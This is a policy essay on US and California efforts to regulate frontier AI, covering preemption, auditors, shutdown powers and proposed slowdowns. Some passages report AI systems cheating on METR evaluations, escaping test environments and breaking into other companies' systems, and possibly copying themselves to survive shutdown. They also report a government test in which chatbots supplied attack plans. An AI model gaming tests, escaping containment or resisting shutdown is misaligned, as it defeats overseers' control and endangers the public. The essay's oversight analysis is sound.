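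Relying on old law also hinders innovators. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, argues that applying old laws to new technology slows progress, and recommends tools such as expiry dates for new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two cases where new rules helped a technology spread. A 2000 law gave electronic signatures legal force, and drone use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016.

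### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by relying on statutes written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to new technologies. They compare it to the "technical debt" programmers incur when they take shortcuts to finish software on time and then spend more and more effort working around them. AI companies train models on data from the web and data brokers, run them on cloud services and distribute them through search engines and app stores. Congress never dealt with the problems in those markets, so a rule for a few frontier developers would leave most of those problems in place.

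Ramzanali and Lenhart's most recent example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. An old statute let officials act quickly, but the public had little chance to see or challenge how they used it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to pass broader rules and create a new expert agency to enforce them.

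Dickinson could answer that this is an argument against executive improvisation, which he also distrusts. He defends courts applying the same rules to everyone, which is quite different from an official bargaining privately with one company. He could add that new statutes create debt of their own. He uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as a case study of biased enforcement. A new AI agency could become outdated or fall under the industry's influence as easily as an old one.

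That answer is weaker where no suitable general law exists. In the Roosevelt Institute's August interview *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), Ramzanali said that Congress should have passed a privacy law at least a decade ago and updated antitrust law years ago. Both could be the kind of broad, durable law that Dickinson admires, and neither would have to mention AI. But Congress never passed the federal privacy law, so judges have no such statute to apply.

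## The view that the obstacle is industry power and political choice

Some critics think that governments could act quickly on AI but choose not to, or that the industry keeps them from acting. Congress may have failed to pass a privacy law for similar reasons, because enough of its members, and the companies that lobby them, preferred not to have one, although its slow procedures may instead explain the failure. If the critics are right about AI, faster procedures alone would achieve little, because the people who now delay rules would look for other ways to do so.

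### Capture and self-regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in 1971, arguing that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Capture can also mean weakening or preventing rules. Either way, a few firms have a lot at stake and can afford lobbyists, while the people a rule would protect are numerous and each gain little from organising. Even without bribery, an official who gets most of her information from the companies, or hopes to work for one, may come to see the problem as they do. AI companies are well placed to influence officials this way because they hold most of the evidence about their own models.

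Kornbluh argues that carmakers, banks and drug companies must follow safety rules, while AI companies have mostly made promises, from a summit in Seoul in 2024 to a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. She cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Investigators pretended to be planning attacks, and four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the power grid, always in less than 12 hours. This is good evidence that the companies' own safeguards have serious gaps, but it doesn't show that a statute would have closed them or that lobbying is the reason there isn't one. Kornbluh blames both "industry capture and sclerotic process" for the weakness of federal agencies, so she accepts part of the structural view.

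### The attempts to block state laws

States have passed AI laws while Congress has not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Much of the industry would prefer federal law to override state law (preemption).

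The Standard (2026) reports that Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, after a last-minute lobbying push by technology groups. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip it from the budget bill. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

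President Trump then turned to executive power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 11 December 2025 he signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

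Even without that power, the administration could put pressure on the states. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it. In June Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so his support for AI regulation evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

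Colorado's case is harder to interpret. Critics of early legislation cite its 2024 law as a cautionary tale. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. EPIC objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The legislators may have been fixing a clumsy law, retreating from a fight with the federal government, or both. The same year, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

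At the end of November 2026, the United States still had no federal statute overriding state AI laws. The veto points that hold up regulation had also blocked such a statute, which the industry wanted.

### The Trahan and Obernolte bill

The bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte began drafting in April, after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, became public on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them.

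CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the draft. It also reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that oversight would rest mostly with a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections". Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

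Much of the early opposition to the bill came from people who wanted more regulation. This weakens the claim that the industry simply blocked it. Defenders of that claim could answer that the industry had been seeking preemption for a year, and that its influence shows in what the sponsors offered in return for audits.

Procedure mattered too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. In July, the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The sponsors had narrowed its preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covers. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft.

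As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. A week later, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December.

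Instead, the sponsors diverged. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for AI that helps build its successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of 1 December Obernolte had not signed on and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so she would probably have to reintroduce the bill.

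### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the group's method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

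The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge, using federal election filings, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

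The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so money alone didn't decide the race. But the spending may have affected other politicians more than it affected Manhattan voters. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could attract $8 million in hostile advertising, and if she drops the bill for that reason, campaign filings won't show it.

The race also hurt the industry's committee. After pushback from OpenAI's employees, Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Shortly before the November midterms, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

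Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. This is weak evidence of influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at twelve competitive races with results by the next morning and found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine. But most of that money came from crypto, and Democrats did well almost everywhere, winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points.

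Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

The committee may not need many reliable allies, though. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Even if all 56 Democrats vote for a bill, its opponents can lose three of the 44 Republicans and still block it. The committee's money might be enough to keep 41 senators opposed even if it couldn't win over a majority, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

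### Public support and public trust

A large share of Americans want more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. In NBC's exit poll on election day, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters in 43 cities also restricted data centres.

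These results are less specific than they look. The last poll combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about electricity bills counts the same as someone who fears losing control of AI. Exit polls also leave out everyone who didn't vote. Concern probably grew during 2026, but these surveys can't prove it because their questions and respondents differed.

They also don't measure legitimacy. A person can believe that AI companies need rules and still doubt that officials would write good ones or enforce them. Public Citizen, for example, wants regulation, but it objected to the June draft because it didn't want to give up state protections in return for oversight by a federal government it considered unreliable. In Utah, Fiefia believes that mandatory audits are popular, yet he and his colleagues are looking for a way to require them without expanding government (Keith (2026), in *Panelists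 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Distrust of regulators can increase support for strict laws. Someone who expects companies to capture the regulator has a reason to want duties and deadlines written into the statute, where officials can't bargain them away. Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules if a federal agency doesn't. Partisanship probably adds to the distrust. A Democrat may want a powerful federal regulator in principle but not one that answers to Trump, and many Republicans would feel the same about a Democratic president. A new agency could therefore begin with broad support for its task and lose much of that support after its first controversial decision.

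### Innovation, China and real disagreement

Opponents of regulation say they are protecting innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, not on an independent estimate.

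CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, which is that laws can impose conflicting duties. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A large company can hire lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one may have to leave the state. This is a real drawback of having many different laws. Floor preemption would reduce it only if most states did not go beyond the federal minimum.

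They also invoke China. Trump says regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. Political leaders outside the United States share the worry about falling behind. President Macron of France warned in 2025 that Europe might have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate (The Indian Express). Competitiveness was also one reason the European Union postponed some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Critics may see industry pressure in that decision, but a government can also sincerely change its mind about the trade-off.

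The Trump administration's policy on chips is hard to reconcile with its position on China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. A government that feared losing its lead above all would probably restrict chips before it resisted safety tests, although officials may have thought that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Members of Congress from both parties have pushed for tighter chip controls, which suggests that many of them mean what they say about China.

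The dispute between Trahan and Obernolte also looks like real disagreement. They wrote the bill together, and both want outside audits. A federal floor would let states respond to new dangers, and Fiefia objects to a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A uniform national rule would be simpler for companies to follow, and one agency could build expertise in enforcing it. Choosing between a floor and a uniform rule takes time even when nobody is acting in bad faith.

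### Telling incapacity from unwillingness

If the main obstacle is political will rather than procedure, Congress should move faster on laws that its leaders and powerful industries want. One recent comparison favours the political explanation. In September 2026, senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, and Trump signed it on 3 December. The same Congress, under the same 60-vote rule, did not vote on the FRONTIER Act in those months.

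The comparison isn't entirely fair, because permitting is a familiar subject and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) says that the committee's Republicans had worked on it throughout the two-year Congress. Congress also didn't pass preemption even though the White House and much of the industry wanted it, which counts against a simple theory of industry control. The two explanations are compatible, since veto points help whoever wants to block legislation, and in most disputes over AI safety law that has been part of the industry.

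Funding for regulators would be a more direct test. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. The June draft would have given the centre $300 million over three years, ten times as much per year. Legislators don't need to understand how a model works to approve that increase. If they keep refusing, the centre's lack of capacity is largely their choice. If they approve the money and the centre still can't hire the people it needs or keep up with new models, the structural view gains support.

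Documents could also help, and Democratic committee leaders have promised to subpoena them. Comparing companies' private requests with successive drafts of the bill would show which changes followed lobbying, but a legislator may have accepted a company's wording because she agreed with it.

The new Congress will also test members' excuse for waiting until after the midterms. If a bill wins majorities in both chambers but then fails to get 60 votes in the Senate or is vetoed, that would suggest the obstacle is political opposition working through the rules, whereas delay among people who already agree would suggest it is the institution itself. Butler, EPIC's director, who wants a strong federal law, told a panel on 1 December that he didn't expect one within a year. By then, some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take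 over part of their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

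## Proposals to speed up institutions or slow down development

Even if Congress passes an AI safety law, the law will have to keep up with models that change within months. Most of the bills and frameworks from the autumn of 2026 try to make oversight faster, through deadlines, expert agencies or licensed private auditors. Some would instead slow AI development to give institutions more time. A report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released in November recommends both approaches.

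### Deadlines and default rules

Kornbluh wants any new AI agency to work under firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if it misses them. Congress tried this with hazardous waste in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency a schedule for setting treatment standards and banned land disposal of any listed waste that still had no standard by May 1990. The agency finished its last batch of standards as the deadline arrived, but it postponed the ban for some wastes because the country had too few plants to treat them.

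A company that dislikes a coming rule normally gains from every month the agency spends answering comments, because the default in the meantime is lenient. A statute could reverse this incentive by setting a strict default. If it barred developers from using their most dangerous models until the agency had published safety standards, they would want the agency to hurry.

The drawback of writing a default rule into law in case an agency misses its deadline is that legislators have to write it before they know much about what it will govern, which is the problem Collingridge described. A crude default matters little if it only pushes the agency to finish its own rule, but it stays in force if the agency never does. Lobbyists would also try to remove a strict default from the bill, so Congress would have to resist them at least once. A deadline without a default is weaker, because agencies often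 miss statutory deadlines and the usual remedy is a lawsuit in which a judge sets a new date.

### Safety levels and a standing agency

According to Kornbluh, Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows nearly threefold in six months, so these standards would be much less out of date than those from a three-year rulemaking.

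Biosafety levels work in a similar way. When a laboratory wants to study a newly discovered virus, experts assign the virus to a level that determines the equipment and precautions, so nobody has to pass a law first. Classifying an AI model is harder because its abilities depend on the tools it can use and how much computing power it has when it runs. The same model might belong in a low level when it writes short answers and in a higher one when it can reason for hours and run its own code. Officials would have to reassess it whenever those conditions changed.

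Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have technical staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the standards for frontier AI. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that government and independent experts would test models continuously, and that auditors would check the models against the standards before release.

Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its staff and powers would already exist when a new danger appeared. But a permanent agency can still be slow. The commission took until January 2023 to certify a small reactor design that NuScale had submitted at the end of 2016.

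Kornbluh would give the agency its own source of money, as Congress did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so that legislators couldn't cut its funding in the annual budget. This protects an agency from Congress better than from the president. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined its next payment from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court now also lets presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. That is one reason Kornbluh wants Congress to write specific duties into the statute. Separate funding also weakens democratic control, because voters' representatives lose one way of correcting an agency that goes wrong.

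### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license regulators whose methods can achieve it. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would supervise the regulators and revoke the licences of those that failed.

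Private regulators could save time because they can replace an outdated test without a new round of notice and comment. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the science better than rules that fix one testing method in law. It expects the government to hold verifiers accountable for "real-world outcomes".

A government can judge verifiers well by outcomes when failures are common, but catastrophes are rare. A standard might allow each of five developers a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If a careless verifier let all five run ten times that risk, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of no catastrophe in five years. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by near misses and by the quality of their work, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed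 to supply.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would require the biggest companies to hire licensed verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, explains how the bill divides developers by size. Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they had followed it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. This second check matters more, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

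Verifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they evaluate pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that the developers will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report to Newsom, on which Hadfield advised, suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors. This would reduce the pressure, but auditors who no longer competed for clients would also have less reason to be quick or inventive, which the market was meant to encourage.

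Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would also have the government assign testers, Kornbluh writes. Their planned SAFE AI Act would require checks before a company released a model or used it widely inside the company. Checks before wide internal use would help with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began before any release. The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). As of 19 November the sponsors had published only an outline and were still asking experts for advice on the text.

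All these designs need more evaluators than exist. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and at that rate one team could complete fewer than five assessments a year. Amuse on X warns that a shortage of approved assessors could effectively ban new competitors. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to review the assessor market every year, which might reveal a shortage but wouldn't train more assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, but a government office would have to hire from the same small group of specialists.

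AI tools could relieve some of the shortage. Regulators could use them to compare a company's safety plan with earlier versions, sort thousands of comments on a draft rule or look for patterns in incident reports, as market supervisors already do with trading data. Officials would still have to check the results, since a court could strike down a rule if the software missed a significant objection. An agency that relied on Claude or ChatGPT to assess Anthropic or OpenAI would also depend on the companies it oversees. And since models have cheated on METR's tests, regulators would need good evidence that a model was reliable before using it to evaluate another.

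### A FINRA for AI

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

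A body of this kind could draw its budget from its members, pay salaries that attract engineers and begin work without waiting for Congress to fund a new agency. But FINRA's authority comes from federal securities laws, which it enforces under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and courts have tied its legitimacy narrowly to that supervision. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official whom Ramzanali and Lenhart quote, concludes that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even under SEC supervision.

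Some of FINRA's speed comes from federal law as well. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC must approve or reject a rule proposed by FINRA within at most 240 days of publishing the proposal. If the SEC does neither, the law treats the rule as approved. Kornbluh recommends this kind of default rule, but an AI industry body wouldn't have one unless Congress wrote it.

A supporter of Hassabis's plan could accept Steele's point and put the new body under a government agency, much as the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers. Better Markets' criticism is harder to answer. A weak self-regulator might still be better than the voluntary White House accord, but Congress might treat it as a reason not to pass anything stronger. Industry support for outside checks also deserves caution. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*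 shows that a leading developer will endorse mandatory audits, but a company can support a rule because it is sensible, cheap to satisfy or expensive for smaller rivals.

### The report to Governor Newsom

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch." The next year he signed a milder law that relied on disclosure. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law has companies design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, and publish evidence about them. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and the evidence can inform stricter rules later.

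But the law limited the evidence the state would receive. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies had to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that had materialised. A company might not have to report a model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. After several such incidents, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. State agencies worked with four outside experts and produced their recommendations in about two months.

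The report proposes mandatory safety standards and continuous oversight by licensed auditors, building on a voluntary licence that California created in September. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, notes that the state would see the auditors' findings unredacted, a condition METR lacked at Anthropic. Companies would have to prove that they complied with the rules, and if they couldn't, a court could stop them from developing models further until they did. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and most reports would be due in two days instead of 15.

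The report also proposes letting officials shut down a model when they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately and the courts would review it afterwards. Usually, a company can sue and keep operating while the case continues. A mistaken order could cut off a service that many people use, so officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and a developer could ask a court to suspend the order. A shutdown would not work if the model had already copied itself elsewhere, so companies would have to test how a shutdown might fail. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also want the largest developers to maintain a working off switch. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging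 AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a bill with that aim, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July.

California legislators return on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, but a law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, more than three years after Newsom's veto. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold over two thirds of the seats, so either route is possible, but the urgency route would let a few reluctant members demand weaker rules.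 Companies could then challenge the law in court, for instance by arguing that it regulates activity outside California.

### The calls to slow down

Other proposals would slow AI development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement. The report to Newsom instead proposes that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable.

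Companies could evade the cap by calling AI research something else, so the law has to define the term to prevent this, as Wiblin points out. The cap would also loosen as a company grows, because it limits the share of computing power used for research, not the amount. If a company's total computing power quadruples each year and its research share is cut from 40 to 20 per cent, the amount used for research returns to its old level after six months.

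Some calls for restraint have come from the industry. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: developers would embed outside evaluators in their companies, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, the news agency ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

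Embedding evaluators is the one step a company can take alone, but it doesn't slow development by itself. Coordinating a slowdown could create legal trouble, since antitrust law often forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Without an exemption or a government order, companies that sincerely want to slow down together may be afraid to discuss it.

### What an extra year or two would buy

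Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in *A* months, that a slowdown delays it by *E* months, and that institutions need *R* months to put a rule into force. The rule is then late by

*R* − *A* − *E*

months, and a negative result means that it arrives in time. Wiblin argues that measures against recursive self-improvement must be in place within nine months at the most. That is a campaigner's estimate, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was more cautious. But if he is right, a three-year rulemaking would be 27 months late. An extra two years would still leave it three months late, and a rule that took seven years would be more than four years late.

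The result changes if institutions also become faster. If agencies published standards in six months, as Kelly proposes, and companies and auditors needed another six months to apply them, the rule would be three months late without a slowdown. With one extra year, it would take effect nine months early. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore help a great deal if agencies had short deadlines, but only a little if they worked at their usual speed.

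A slowdown also has to last longer than the time it gains. Developers would have to work at half speed for two years to delay a capability by one year. This assumes that nobody else develops the capability first and that institutions start work immediately. Institutions would lose the extra time if legislators took the slowdown as a sign that the danger had passed.

### Slowing down alongside rivals

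Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and he called the demands for one a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He could argue that nobody needs to coordinate companies if they already stop when they find a problem.

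Other companies' pauses give him some support. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the training that prepared its latest models for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that, after another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions probably cost money, and no law required them.

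But the companies mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In November METR still found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Competition also limits how long a company will wait. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Such a company can't be relied on to pause in a close race, when a pause matters most.

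An agreement could help, but each company would have to believe that the others were keeping it. A company gains from cheating if the profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The June draft of the Trahan and Obernolte bill sets a maximum fine of $1 million a day, so six months of cheating would cost a company about $180 million at most, even if inspectors were certain to catch it. That is less than 4 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion a year. A court order to stop development would be a much stronger deterrent.

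Inspectors can probably spot a very large training run because it uses many chips and a lot of electricity. AI systems doing research are harder to identify, since they can run on the same chips as systems that answer customers' questions. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could look for this research by reading logs and interviewing staff, but the company would have to let them report what they found.

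No such evaluators work across borders. Cantwell wants a secure channel to China for AI emergencies, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down. Kornbluh reports that Chinese developers have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models, so they might use a pause to catch up. Yet if they progress partly by copying, slower American development would also give them less to copy. This only partly answers Trump, because Chinese developers can also do their own research. A slowdown that both governments could verify, for example by monitoring large data centres, would answer him better, but they would have to agree to it first.

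California avoids part of this problem because several leading developers are based there. Wiblin argues that they couldn't move their researchers out of the state within months, and that the law could, with some limits, also cover companies that only do business there. The state could then hold direct competitors to the same cap and have its licensed auditors check their quarterly reports. Auditors who measure how much computing power goes to AI research can help enforce either a safety standard or a speed limit, so California wouldn't need separate inspectorates.

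Legislators might still adopt only the safety standard. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named most of its main proposals, including the shutdown power, but not the cap on AI research. If legislators leave out the cap, auditors inside the companies could see AI research accelerate, but the state might have to wait for an emergency before it could order anyone to stop.

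## Measures of governance capacity and what they show over time

Faster rulemaking or slower AI development would each help close the gap between AI capabilities and the rules that govern them. Suppose AI capability doubles every *D* months and a rule reflects what lawmakers knew *L* months before it takes effect. Giving an agency a deadline shortens *L*, while slowing AI development lengthens *D*. Whether governance is falling further behind depends on how *D* and *L* have changed, and researchers know much more about *D* than about *L*.

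### The gap formula

If capability starts at *C* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches *C* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. A rule that applies at that point reflects the capability of *L* months earlier, which was *C* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*). Dividing the first by the second gives

gap = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The starting level and the date cancel out, so as long as *L* and *D* stay the same, a law that applies in 2034 will be exactly as far behind, in relative terms, as one that applied in 2024. The gap widens only if *D* falls or *L* rises, so fast progress alone doesn't widen it. If *D* fell from seven months to four, lawmakers who used to take 39 months would have to finish in about 22 to keep the gap the same.

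A constant ratio can still hide a growing difference. If the gap is a factor of 48, a rule written for models that handle one-minute tasks would apply to models that handle 48-minute tasks. The next rule, written for those models, would apply to models that handle 38-hour tasks, which is most of a working week.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by 14 to 15 points a year, gives a third result. At that rate, a 39-month lag equals 46 to 49 points whenever it begins. On this scale, the gap widened only because progress sped up in 2024.

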